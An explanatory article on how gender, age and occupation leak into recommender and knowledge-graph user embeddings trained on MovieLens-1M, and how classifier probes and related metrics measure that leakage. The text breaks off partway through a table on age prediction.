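# How gender, age and other protected attributes leak into knowledge graph and user embeddings, and how the leakage is detected

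## Embeddings, protected attributes and what counts as a leak

A recommender system picks films, songs, products or posts for a person, using records of what that person and others have done. Many such systems represent each person and each item as an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that a model learns, and compare these vectors instead of the records. Researchers use the term leakage for the information these vectors often carry about a user's gender, age or occupation, even when nobody gave the model those facts.

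Protected attributes are personal characteristics, such as gender and age, that a system is not supposed to use or reveal. The terms "sensitive attribute" and "private attribute" have much the same meaning in this field.

Researchers knew that behaviour can reveal attributes such as gender and age before anyone tested recommender embeddings for them. Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis (2012), in *BlurMe*, inferred gender from film ratings alone, once a fairly small number of users had disclosed theirs. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used the Facebook Likes of some 58,000 American volunteers. They compressed each person's Likes into 100 numbers, effectively an embedding, and predicted gender and age from those. Given a random man and a random woman, their model correctly identified which was which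 93% of the time (guessing gives 50%), and its age estimates correlated with real age at 0.75.

### Triples, vectors and link prediction

A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each stored as a triple: a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. A film rating can be stored this way, as (user 17, rated 5, *Toy Story*), and so can a citation, as (paper A, cites, paper B). A million ratings make a graph of a million triples, in which two users are connected only through the films they have both rated.

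Embedding the graph means learning a vector for every entity and some numbers for every relation, so that a scoring function S gives a high score to any triple that is likely to be true. Scoring the triples that are missing from the graph is called link prediction. Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, note that this task covers basic recommendation, filling gaps in a knowledge base, and even sorting entities into classes.

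Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *EXTRACT*, show how it works for films. They treat the five possible star ratings as five relations. To predict what user h would give film t, their model scores all five triples and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(r) = exp S(h, r, t) / Σ exp S(h, r′, t), summing over the five ratings r′

The model predicts the average rating, weighted by those probabilities. If it puts 40% on five stars, 40% on four, 10% on three and 5% each on two and one, it predicts 4.05 stars. Guo and colleagues trained the model only on users, ratings and films, without the users' personal details. On the tenth of the ratings they held back, the root mean square error was 0.88 stars.

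The coordinates of a finished vector have no labels such as "likes westerns", so nobody can read a user's tastes or gender from them by eye. This is still true of current systems. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, describes user embeddings as dense summaries of past actions and preferences, which companies compare or feed into other models, including language models. The paper adds that auditing what such a vector contains about a user is not straightforward.

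### MovieLens-1M

Much of the public evidence on user embeddings is based on one old dataset, the *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003). It comes from GroupLens, a University of Minnesota research group that runs a film recommendation site. It holds 1,000,209 ratings by 6,040 people who joined the site in 2000, each of whom rated at least 20 films. The catalogue has about 3,900 titles, but only 3,706 have a rating, which is why papers give different numbers of films. A separate file gives each user's gender (M or F), one of seven age bands and one of 21 occupation codes, such as "programmer", "homemaker" or "K-12 student".

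Users supplied these details voluntarily, and GroupLens warns in the documentation that nobody checked them. GroupLens included only users who had given at least some demographic information, so the dataset leaves out people who chose to disclose nothing, for whom leakage matters most.

Mansoury, Dehpanah and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Potential Factors Associated with Gender Discrimination in Collaborative Recommender Systems*, count 4,331 men and 1,709 women in the dataset. Guessing "man" for every user would therefore be right 71.7% of the time without using the embeddings, and a test for gender leakage has to beat that baseline to show anything. For age, the baseline is 34.7%, the share of users in the largest band (ages 25 to 34) reported by Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018) in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*.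 An accuracy of 70% would therefore be below the baseline for gender, while 45% would be well above it for age.

Men also rate more films each. Mansoury and colleagues trained on four fifths of the data, in which the average man has 139 ratings and the average woman 115. About three quarters of these ratings therefore come from men, so the films' vectors fit men's opinions better than women's.

Researchers still use MovieLens-1M. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization*, a paper from October 2026, uses the dataset to check that its method scales. This continued use makes results easy to compare across two decades, but they describe 6,040 early web users and what they thought of films at the time.

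### Leakage as mutual information

Write z for a user's embedding and a for the attribute. The embedding leaks the attribute when the two are statistically dependent, which is to say when their mutual information is above zero:

I(z; a) = H(a) − H(a | z) > 0

H(a) is the uncertainty about the attribute without the vector, and H(a | z) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. The difference, I(z; a), is how much the vector reduces the uncertainty. For gender in MovieLens-1M, H(a) is about 0.86 bits (an even split would give exactly 1), so I(z; a) can range from 0, where the vector gives no information about gender, to 0.86, where it determines every user's gender.

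Bose and Hamilton arrive at the same quantity by imagining a user who can press a button marked "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies". The user presumably expects the recommendations to stop depending on gender in any way. Enforcing this film by film is impractical, since there may be millions of possible links to score for each user. But if the system's scores depend on the user only through z, it is enough to make z independent of a, which means reducing I(z; a) to zero, because every score computed from z is then independent of gender too.

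Under this strict standard, any dependence counts, however faint, even if the recommender never uses it. A vector that tracks a liking for musicals leaks gender if that liking is somewhat more common among women, even if gender does not cause it. Resheff and colleagues argue that a recommender cannot be accurate without leaking some information about attributes that are strongly enough related to taste.

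Researchers cannot observe I(z; a) directly, so they usually test for leakage with a probe, a classifier trained on the frozen embeddings of one set of users and tested on another. Testing on different users matters because every user has a unique vector, so a lookup table from vectors to genders would be right about every user in it without showing that the embeddings leak gender. If the probe beats the baseline on the new users by more than chance would explain, the embeddings leak the attribute. A probe that doesn't beat the baseline is weaker evidence that there is no leakage, because a different classifier might have succeeded.

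### Predictable attributes, unequal outputs and harm

A successful probe shows that someone could work out the attribute from the vector, but not that the system treats men and women differently. Different treatment, in turn, does not by itself show that anyone is worse off. Discussions of bias in recommenders often confuse these claims.

A recommender can be less accurate for women than for men even if it learns no embeddings that could leak gender. Mansoury and colleagues gave each MovieLens-1M user a list of ten recommended films under four algorithms and measured precision, the share of the ten that appeared among the user's held-out ratings. Precision was lower for women under all four. With the most accurate algorithm it was 0.175 for women and 0.242 for men, and with the least accurate it was 0.095 and 0.133. Two of the four are nearest-neighbour methods, which compare rating records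 directly and learn no embeddings. Part of the gap may come from the measure, since users with more ratings have more held-out films that the list can match. With some algorithms, however, the gap remained between men and women who had rated similar numbers of films.

As Bose and Hamilton note, zero leakage implies demographic parity, meaning that the distribution of recommendations is the same for men and women. Accuracy can still differ between the two groups. If their tastes differ on average, recommendations that ignore the difference may well suit the larger group better.

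Whether a leak also causes harm depends on what the system is used for. In *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias* (2023), Beattie, Lin and colleagues at Spotify use "bias" for a measurable skew and "harm" for its possible consequences. They distinguish allocative harm, where one group gets less of something such as exposure, from representational harm, where a system reinforces a stereotype about a group. A woman whose vector leads to more romantic comedies in her recommendations may be pleased, bored or insulted, and measuring the vector won't show which. Using the same vector to choose which job advertisements she sees would be more serious.

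### Why people worry about it, and a case for leaving it alone

One worry is privacy. Resheff and colleagues describe an attacker who has the users' vectors and knows the gender of some of the users. The attacker trains a classifier on those users and applies it to everyone else, including people who never disclosed their gender, without needing the original ratings. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) extends the concern to item embeddings, showing that they can reveal which items they represent and that this can help re-identify users.

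Leakage can also lead to unequal treatment. Lenders in most countries are not allowed to use gender or race to model risk, as Resheff and colleagues point out, but leaving these attributes out of the data does not guarantee that they have no effect on the result.

Reuse makes both problems harder to control. Companies often pass vectors from one system to another as inputs, and Beattie and colleagues warn that a skew in the vectors can carry over to the next model and grow there. The team that receives the vectors may be building something quite different from a film recommender, and may not know that they encode gender.

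A simple objection to all this is that men and women do watch different films on average, and a recommender is supposed to learn from what people watch. *Beyond Parity* (2017), by Yao and Huang, gives figures for five genres in MovieLens-1M, based on users who had rated at least 50 films in those genres.

| Genre | Ratings per woman | Ratings per man | Average score, women | Average score, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
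| Romance | 54.79 | 36.97 | 3.64 | 3.55 |
| Musical | 15.04 | 10.83 | 3.79 | 3.58 |
| Crime | 17.45 | 23.90 | 3.65 | 3.68 |
| Sci-fi | 31.19 | 50.46 | 3.42 | 3.44 |
| Action | 52.00 | 82.97 | 3.45 | 3.45 |

Yao and Huang picked these genres because the gender difference was noticeable, so other genres may well show less of one. Even in these genres, except for musicals, men and women give nearly the same scores. They differ mostly in which films they rate. To recommend films well, a system has to distinguish a user who has rated fifty romances from one who has rated none, and a vector that records this difference will correlate with gender even if nobody intends it to.

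Some users seem to prefer gender-biased recommendations. *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations*, a 2025 user study by Krause, Göritz and colleagues, found that women rated the biased recommendations significantly higher than the de-biased ones, while men showed no preference. Most participants were women, so it is hard to tell whether gender or group size explains the difference. Even a user who likes the biased recommendations may not want everyone who handles her embedding to be able to infer her gender.

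### Gender, age and inferred data in EU law

European Union law protects people more firmly against discrimination based on gender and age than against disclosure of these attributes. Article 21 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds that include sex and age. Directive 2000/78/EC prohibits age discrimination in employment. Directive 2006/54/EC covers sex discrimination in employment, and Directive 2004/113/EC covers it in access to goods and services but exempts the content of media and advertising.

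Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on the list, but they are still personal data, so the regulation's ordinary rules apply to them.

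In 2022, the EU Court of Justice held that publishing data liable to disclose a person's sexual orientation indirectly counts as processing special-category data (Case C-184/20). The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A partner's name can disclose a person's sexual orientation even when nobody has recorded it.

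On that reasoning, an embedding from which someone can deduce religion or sexual orientation might also fall under Article 9. Kosinski and colleagues showed that such deductions are possible in practice when they used Likes to tell a random gay man from a random straight man 88% of the time. But the Court was considering a named partner, from which sexual orientation can be deduced in one step, and it did not say how reliable a statistical guess must be for the same rule to apply. Gender and age are not special categories under Article 9, whether declared or deduced.

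## How attributes enter vectors that were never given them

Guo and colleagues trained their *EXTRACT* embeddings on film ratings alone, then tested them for gender. Before training, when the vectors were random, a classifier separated men from women no better than chance. After training, it was right 73% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of men and women, so the information about gender must have come from the ratings.

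### Training on ratings

Every user, every film and each of the five possible ratings starts with a vector of random numbers. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, use the same set-up with 50 numbers per user. A scoring function then combines the vectors of a user (h), a rating (r) and a film (t) into one number. *EXTRACT* uses a function called DistMult, which multiplies the three vectors position by position and adds up the results:

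S(h, r, t) = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + h₅₀r₅₀t₅₀

Suppose the first number in the five-star vector is large and positive. A user and a film then get a higher score for five stars if their first numbers have the same sign, and a lower score if the signs are opposite.

TransE, a common alternative, adds where DistMult multiplies:

S(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

Here a rating is a vector added to the user's vector. The minus sign gives a higher score when this sum is closer to the film's vector.

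Training adjusts the vectors until true triples score higher than false ones. The dataset holds only true triples, so Guo and colleagues make false ones by corrupting them. If user 17 gave *Toy Story* five stars, (user 17, rated 2, *Toy Story*) is a corrupted triple, and so is (user 17, rated 5, some random film). For each true triple, they generate ten false ones with a wrong user or film and four with a wrong rating. A random swap rarely produces a true triple, because only about 4% of possible user-film pairs have a rating.

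The loss, which *EXTRACT* takes over from Bose and Hamilton, is

L = −Σ log [ exp S(f) / (exp S(f) + Σ exp S(f′)) ]

where f is a true triple, f′ runs over its corrupted versions, and the outer sum covers all the true triples. The fraction is a softmax like the one that turns scores into rating probabilities, except that the true triple now competes with wrong users and films as well as wrong ratings. If the model gives the true triple a probability of 0.5, that triple adds 0.69 to the loss, and at a probability of 0.99 it adds only 0.01. The training program goes through the data 300 times (300 epochs), each time changing the vectors slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gender appears nowhere in the formula.

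### How shared ratings pull users together

The formula doesn't compare users' tastes directly either, yet users with similar ratings end up with similar vectors. Chen, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ReFactor GNNs*, show why by writing out a single training step for DistMult. When user h has given film t the rating r, the user's vector changes like this:

h ← h + α ( r ⊙ t − Σ P(t′) r ⊙ t′ )

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying position by position, α is the step size, and P(t′) is the probability that the model currently assigns to each candidate t′ in place of the true film. The first term pulls the user's vector towards the film she rated, adjusted for the rating she gave it. The second pushes it away from the model's prediction. If the model predicts the film perfectly, the two terms cancel and the vector doesn't change. Chen and colleagues compare the true film with every other entity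 in the graph, while *EXTRACT* uses a handful of corrupted triples, some with wrong ratings. The two terms work the same way in both methods.

To show the effect on two users, this example uses vectors of two numbers and a model that chooses only between five stars and one star for a single film. The film's vector is (0.8, 0.4), the five-star vector is (1, 0.5) and the one-star vector is (−1, 0.5). Users A and B start with different vectors, and both gave the film five stars. The table shows one update with a step size of 0.1, keeping the film and rating vectors fixed.

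| | Starting vector | Predicted chance of five stars | Vector after one update | New predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | (0.10, −0.20) | 54% | (0.17, −0.20) | 57% |
| User B | (−0.30, 0.10) | 38% | (−0.20, 0.10) | 42% |

Both vectors move in the same direction, and B's moves further because the prediction for B was worse. The gap between their first numbers shrinks from 0.40 to 0.37. The vector of a user who gave the film one star would have moved the other way.

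Across a million ratings and 300 epochs, these small moves add up. Chen and colleagues note that the random starting values hardly matter once training has converged. A user's vector then depends mainly on which films the user rated and how.

Each film's vector also moves towards the vectors of the users who rated it. After one step, a user's vector contains a little of each film she rated. After two steps, it also contains a little of the other people who rated those films, so it reflects their behaviour as well as her own. In general, t steps carry information across t links of the graph, as Chen and colleagues prove for DistMult.

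### From tastes to demographics

So far this explains why vectors record taste. Kozaczuk and colleagues offer a model of taste that makes the link to demographics easy to derive. They assume that a population shares a set of behavioural modes, such as "dog lovers" on a shopping site or "binge-watchers" on a streaming service. Each user mixes a few of them, with weights w_k that add up to 1. Every purchase or viewing comes from one of the user's modes, picked at random according to the weights. The user's vector u is then approximately

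u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K

where d_k, the centroid of mode k, is the average vector of someone who behaves purely in that mode. A user who is 70% dog lover and 30% new parent has a vector about 70% of the way from the new-parent centroid to the dog-lover centroid.

How well the equation holds depends on how the system makes its vectors:

- If a user's vector is the average of fixed vectors for the items she chose, the equation is exact in expectation. An individual's vector still scatters around the predicted point, and it scatters more if she has chosen only a few items. Applying a fixed linear transformation afterwards, such as a projection to fewer dimensions, makes no difference.
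- Transformers, the neural networks behind many current recommenders, produce a vector for each position in a user's history. If the system averages these, the equation is an approximation, which relies on the hypothesis that transformers represent concepts as directions that add together.
- Some systems keep only the vector at one position, usually the last. For these, Kozaczuk and colleagues merely conjecture that something similar holds, and they leave the test to future work.

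A test of the first two cases used about 100,000 synthetic shoppers whose true weights on 75 modes were known. The weights recovered by the best linear readout had a cosine similarity to the true ones of 0.85 for averaged product vectors and 0.78 for averaged transformer vectors of the same length, where 1 is a perfect match. The approximation therefore holds fairly well for a transformer, but the shoppers followed the theory's own assumptions. Real viewers don't pick each film independently of the last one. For example, someone who has just watched the first film in a trilogy is more likely to pick the second.

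The vectors in *EXTRACT* fit none of these cases exactly. A DistMult vector is built from film vectors, but those change during training and the ratings rescale them, so the equation is best taken as a rough guide for DistMult.

Demographics follow in one more line. Average the equation over all women and over all men, and subtract:

mean vector of women − mean vector of men ≈ Σ (women's average w_k − men's average w_k) d_k

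The two means are equal only if men and women have the same average weight on every mode, or if the differences cancel out.

On MovieLens, the averages for women and men clearly differ. In the figures from Yao and Huang given earlier, romance accounts for 32% of women's ratings across the five genres and 18% of men's, while action accounts for 31% of women's and 40% of men's. These figures count a film once for each genre it belongs to.

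Kozaczuk and colleagues also found traces of demographics in the modes they recovered from MovieLens with a sparse autoencoder. They took 14 gender, age and occupation labels that no part of their system had seen, and used a language model to pick the modes that sounded relevant to each label. Ranking users by those modes gave an average AUC of 0.58 with one transformer and 0.60 with another, where guessing gives 0.5. The result is weak, but the ranking used no classifier trained on the labels, only a language model's predictions of what, say, a retired person or a student would watch.

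### How small differences add up

How well anyone can guess an individual's gender depends on both the difference between the two averages and how much people of the same gender vary.

Suppose there are two modes, romance and action. Women's average weight on romance is 0.6 and men's is 0.4, so the average man and the average woman both watch plenty of each. Within each gender, individual weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. Because there are only two modes, a user's vector lies on the line between the romance and action centroids, and its position there gives the user's weight on romance.

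If there are equal numbers of men and women, the best rule is to guess "woman" whenever the weight is above 0.5. That threshold is 0.1, or half a standard deviation, from each group's average. In a bell curve, this means the rule is right for 69% of people. It misclassifies the other 31% because many men like romance and many women like action.

If the vector records four differences of this size, independent of each other within each gender, we can add the four weights together. The gap between the averages then quadruples, from 0.2 to 0.8, but the standard deviation only doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4, because one person's unusual tastes partly cancel out. The threshold is now one standard deviation from each average, so the guess is right 84% of the time.

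In general, for n independent differences of size δ and a standard deviation of σ, the accuracy is Φ(√n × δ / (2σ)), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below the point x standard deviations above its average. The table also includes a difference too small to notice in a single user.

| Average weight, women and men | Number of independent differences | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 1 | 69% |
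| 0.60 and 0.40 | 4 | 84% |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 9 | 93% |
| 0.52 and 0.48 | 1 | 54% |
| 0.52 and 0.48 | 25 | 69% |
| 0.52 and 0.48 | 100 | 84% |

About 38 of the smaller differences would be enough to reach the 73% that Guo and colleagues measured in *EXTRACT*. Because a classifier adds up many weak hints, no single film or genre has to reveal a user's gender, and a person reading the ratings might not spot anything typical of either gender.

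Assuming independence overstates the accuracy. Someone who likes romantic comedies probably likes romantic dramas too, so the second preference adds less information than the first. If each pair of the four larger differences has a correlation of 0.5, accuracy falls from 84% to 74%. With perfect correlation it falls back to 69%, because the four differences then give no more information than one. Real tastes overlap a great deal, which may partly explain why gender is far from perfectly predictable on MovieLens, despite its thousands of films.

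### Leakage grows during training

If vectors pick up demographics by learning taste, the leakage should increase as the model learns. Guo and colleagues tested this in a 2025 paper by comparing vectors, apparently trained with TransE, after 5 and 300 epochs. They measured the link to gender, age and occupation with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of attributes and of vector coordinates that correlate most strongly. The correlation was about 1.5 times higher at epoch 300 than at epoch 5.

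After 5 epochs, less than 2% of the way through training, the correlation had already reached about two thirds of its final level. Broad differences in taste seem to enter the vectors early, so stopping training sooner would leave much of the leakage in place and would probably make the recommendations worse. But these are two measurements of one model on one dataset, and they don't show whether the correlation rises steadily or levels off long before epoch 300.

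### What graph neural networks take from neighbours

In DistMult, information from other users arrives indirectly, one training step at a time. A graph neural network has a direct route, because it computes each vector from the vectors of its neighbours in the graph. LightGCN is a simple and widely used example. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation*, use it as their base model and give its rule, which for a single user u is

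x_u (next layer) = Σ x_v (this layer) / √(n_u n_v)

The sum runs over the films v that the user has rated, n_u is the number of those films, and n_v is the number of people who have rated film v. Film vectors update in the same way from the vectors of the users who rated them. With two layers, a user's final vector is the average of her own learned vector, a blend of the vectors of the films she rated, and a blend of the vectors of everyone who rated those films.

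If women tend to rate the same films as other women, a woman's blend contains more women than a man's does. Averaging helps bring out this difference because the quirks of individual neighbours largely cancel, while what they share remains. Xu and colleagues argue that attributes spread across the whole graph in this way, and that even harmless features can come to encode them. They illustrate the process with a diagram of a few users and films.

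*Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2021) compares a graph network with matrix factorisation, a standard method that learns one vector per user and per film without computing anything from neighbours. Neither model saw any user attributes. The researchers trained a linear classifier on four fifths of the users to predict gender from each user's vector, and tested it on the rest. They then repeated the test on averages of the vectors around each user, excluding the user's own vector from the input. The table gives the AUC for gender on MovieLens-1M.

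| Input to the classifier | Matrix factorisation | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own vector | 0.662 | 0.704 |
| Average one link away (films the user rated) | 0.618 | 0.680 |
| Average two links away | 0.510 | 0.581 |
| Average three links away | 0.500 | 0.513 |

The graph network leaked more than matrix factorisation in every row. Two links away, the signal was almost gone with matrix factorisation but still clear with the graph network. By three links it had nearly gone from both. Wu and colleagues note that at that distance the neighbourhoods of different users largely overlap, and averages taken over nearly the same people and films reveal little about any one person.

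The average vector of the films a user had rated predicted the user's gender almost as well as the user's own vector did, although films have no gender. Anyone who has the film vectors and a list of what someone watched can compute that average, even if the platform never releases any user vectors.

The MovieLens test covered only about 1,200 users, so chance could account for part of the gap between the two models' scores of 0.662 and 0.704. The graph network also leaked more on a much larger dataset, with about 360,000 users of the music site Last.fm, but the gap was smaller, at 0.570 against 0.551. With so many users, that gap is unlikely to be chance. Both Last.fm scores are low, though, and gender was much harder to predict from those vectors than from the MovieLens ones.

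It is also hard to tell how much of the extra leakage comes from the neighbours themselves, because the graph network predicted ratings more accurately on both datasets, and a model that captures taste better should leak more whether or not it uses neighbours. Wu and colleagues think that using the graph makes up for the shortage of data about each user, and so brings out hidden features that happen to correlate with gender. If so, the effect may be strongest for people who have rated few films, since their vectors depend more on other people's behaviour.

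### Why deleting the gender column does not help

Guo and colleagues, Bose and Hamilton, and Wu and colleagues all removed gender from the data before training, but they could still predict it from the vectors.

Information theory gives the reason in a single inequality. Write R for the complete table of ratings. The training program computes a user's vector z from R and some random starting numbers, which have nothing to do with anyone's gender a. Processing data in this way can't add information about gender, but it can preserve what is there:

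I(z; a) ≤ I(R; a)

Deleting the gender column doesn't change the ratings R, so the upper limit on I(z; a), the information the embedding z carries about gender a, stays the same. To reduce I(z; a) to zero, training would have to discard everything in the ratings that relates to gender. A loss that rewards only accurate predictions doesn't encourage this, and it favors keeping that information whenever it helps predict a rating.

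The inequality also limits how much graph networks can amplify leakage. No model can put more information about gender into a vector than the whole table of ratings contains. But a graph network can keep more of that information than matrix factorisation does, or arrange it so that a simple classifier can detect it more easily.

If a system uses gender as an input, deleting that column stops recommendations from depending on what the user entered in a form, but the vectors can still pick up gender from the user's behaviour. Deletion can also make the leakage harder to notice, because a company that holds no gender labels has nothing to test its vectors against.

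Deleting the films with the most lopsided audiences would go further, because it would change R. But it would worsen recommendations for the users who like those films, and the many slight differences in the rest of the catalogue would remain. In the example above, a hundred differences of 0.52 against 0.48 reveal as much as four of 0.6 against 0.4, and nobody would delete a film over a difference of 0.52 against 0.48.

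## Predicting gender and age from the vectors with a classifier

Most of the evidence for leakage comes from probes. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Train the recommender without the protected attribute, then freeze the user vectors so that the test cannot change them.
2. Split the users at random into two groups, often 80% for training the probe and 20% for testing it.
3. Train the probe on the first group, with the vectors as input and the attribute as the answer.
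4. Use the probe to predict the attribute of everyone in the second group.
5. Compare the score with the baseline.

A single random split may be easy by chance, so many researchers use five-fold cross-validation. This repeats the test five times, each time on a different fifth of the users, and averages the scores.

An attacker who wanted to infer undisclosed attributes would also train a classifier on the vectors of users whose attributes are known. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) calls this an attribute inference attack and the attacker's labelled users a "shadow dataset". A probe's score therefore also estimates how well an attacker could do with the same number of labelled users.

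### Why 73% can mean a lot or almost nothing

For their *EXTRACT* test, Guo and colleagues drew a sample with equal numbers of men and women, trained a logistic regression on 80% of it and tested it on the rest, which gave the 73% accuracy reported earlier. If they kept all 1,709 women and as many men, the test group had about 684 people. Random guessing would get 50% of them right, give or take about 2 points, so 73% is far above what luck could produce.

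On the full dataset, an accuracy of 73% would be hard to tell from the 71.7% achieved by always guessing "man". In a test group of 1,208 people, a fifth of the dataset, the difference is only 16 correct answers, which could easily be due to chance.

Two other measures avoid this problem. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of men and women the probe classifies correctly, so always guessing "man" scores 50% however many men there are. AUC uses the probe's confidence scores instead of its final guesses. It is the chance that a random woman gets a higher "woman" score than a random man, so it doesn't depend on the gender mix or on the score cutoff for guessing "woman".

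The table compares these measures on the MovieLens-1M gender mix, assuming the probe's scores for men and for women follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give 73% on a balanced sample.

| Method | Men right | Women right | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "man" | 100% | 0% | 72% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Probe, line halfway between the two averages | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 0.81 |
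| Same probe, line placed for highest accuracy | 91% | 44% | 78% | 68% | 0.81 |

The first two rows have nearly the same accuracy, although one method ignores the vectors and the other extracts a lot of information about gender from them. The last two rows use the same probe on the same vectors, but their accuracy differs by 5 points. A probe trained on the unbalanced data will usually be close to the last row, because guessing "man" in doubtful cases raises accuracy when most users are men.

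### Gender in film embeddings

In 2018, Resheff and colleagues gave an early demonstration that gender can be predicted from user vectors. Their vectors came from Bayesian Personalized Ranking, here a form of matrix factorisation trained to rank films for each user. They left the data's gender mix unchanged and used a one-layer classifier to predict each user's gender. It was right for 77.0% of users when each vector had 10 numbers, 77.6% with 20 and 77.8% with 50, against the baseline of 71.7%.

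The 77.8% is almost exactly what the table gives for a probe that would score 73% on a balanced sample. So the two studies probably found about the same amount of leakage, even though they used different recommenders and the margin is 6 points here and 23 points in *EXTRACT*.

In the 2018 study, longer vectors leaked more without improving recommendations. The held-out film appeared in the top ten for 3.05% of users when the vectors had 10 numbers and 2.65% when they had 50, a drop small enough that it could be partly due to chance.

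In 2019, Bose and Hamilton tested a recommender that represented each user with 30 numbers. They trained a nine-layer neural network to predict gender from these vectors, using 90% of the users for training and the other 10% for testing. It reached an AUC of 0.712, or about 65% balanced accuracy under the bell-curve assumption. Guo and colleagues predicted gender more accurately with a much simpler probe, even though their recommender predicted ratings slightly less well (an error of 0.88 stars against 0.865). Bose and Hamilton's vectors may have contained less information about gender, or a nine-layer network may have been hard to train on about 5,400 people.

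Newer recommenders leak at least as much. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *LEGO*, tested three of them before trying to remove anything. Their probe was a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, and they used five-fold cross-validation. Balanced accuracy for gender on MovieLens-1M was:

- 76.1% for neural collaborative filtering, which uses a neural network to match users with items;
- 72.1% for MultVAE, which compresses a user's whole history into one vector;
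- 71.3% for LightGCN, the graph network described earlier.

Another group (Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues, 2024) also tested MultVAE and measured a similar 69.8% in *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*.

In Wu and colleagues' comparison, a graph network leaked more than plain matrix factorisation. In *LEGO*, however, the graph network leaked less than neural collaborative filtering and gave better recommendations, with the held-out film in the top ten for 9.1% of users against 8.2%. A recommender therefore doesn't always leak more when it uses a graph network or is more accurate.

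### What different probes can find

The simplest common probe is logistic regression. It gives each of the vector's numbers a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(woman | z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b)))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b that best fit the labelled users. These define a flat boundary through the space of vectors, and the classifier labels users on one side as women and those on the other as men. A linear classifier suits a signal made of many slight differences in taste, because the weighted sum can combine them all. It also suits the weighted-sum model of Kozaczuk and colleagues, in which a difference in average tastes shifts one group's vectors in a single direction.

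A linear probe can miss other kinds of leakage. Suppose that women's values on one coordinate are all close to 0, while half of the men's are close to −1 and the other half close to +1. A plot would show this pattern clearly, but any nonzero weight helps the probe classify one half of the men and hurts equally with the other half, so training sets the weight to zero and the probe can only guess.

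A multi-layer network can predict gender even when men's values lie at both ends of a dimension and women's lie in the middle. One hidden unit can detect values above 0.5, another can detect values below −0.5, and the output layer can predict that the user is a man if either unit activates. With enough units, a network can approximate a boundary of almost any shape. However, it has many more weights than a linear classifier and needs more labelled users to fit them well.

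Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Each tree applies a series of tests to single coordinates, such as whether the seventh number is above 0.3. Two tests are enough for the example with men at both ends. Trees are less suited to a signal spread thinly over all the coordinates, because they have to approximate a slanted boundary with many small steps.

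According to Feng and colleagues, researchers who inferred gender from film ratings began with logistic regression, and later studies got better results with multi-layer networks. For embeddings, *Reproducibility Companion Paper* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares a neural network with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. Both were tested on two recommenders, LightGCN and NMF, a neural version of matrix factorisation. The three datasets were MovieLens-1M, the older and smaller MovieLens-100K, which has 943 users, and LFM-2b, which records what people listened to on the music site Last.fm. The table gives the results for gender before any attempt to remove it from the embeddings.

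| Dataset | Recommender | Network: accuracy | Network: AUC | Boosted trees: accuracy | Boosted trees: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | NMF | 75.7% | 0.833 | 71.7% | 0.794 |
| MovieLens-1M | LightGCN | 72.3% | 0.808 | 68.3% | 0.746 |
| MovieLens-100K | NMF | 66.1% | 0.731 | 65.0% | 0.710 |
| MovieLens-100K | LightGCN | 63.0% | 0.691 | 61.7% | 0.665 |
| LFM-2b | NMF | 65.0% | 0.710 | 63.7% | 0.686 |
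| LFM-2b | LightGCN | 64.7% | 0.707 | 60.4% | 0.653 |

The precision and recall that Li and colleagues report with these scores are consistent only if about half of the test users were women, so the baseline for accuracy is 50%. The 71.7% for boosted trees in the first row therefore shows clear leakage. It matches the share of men in the full dataset only by coincidence.

The network did better than the trees in all six rows, by 1 to 4 points, which suggests that gender information is spread over many coordinates. NMF leaked more than LightGCN in every pair, as neural collaborative filtering did in *LEGO*. The two papers share several authors and the same general set-up, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent studies would be.

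Scores on MovieLens-100K are about 10 points lower than on MovieLens-1M, although both datasets come from the same film site. MovieLens-100K has fewer ratings per person, so its vectors may contain less information about each user. It also has fewer people to train the probe on, so the probe may miss more of the information the vectors do contain. The scores alone are not enough to tell these two explanations apart.

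More flexible probes do not always score higher than linear ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared the two on small sequence models trained on artificial tasks, rather than on recommenders. A network with one hidden layer scored slightly higher than a linear probe on one group of models (0.969 against 0.961 at one layer) and lower on another (0.525 against 0.560).

### Age and occupation

For age, the published results look inconsistent until one checks how many groups the probe had to choose from.

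| Study | Age groups | Measure | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
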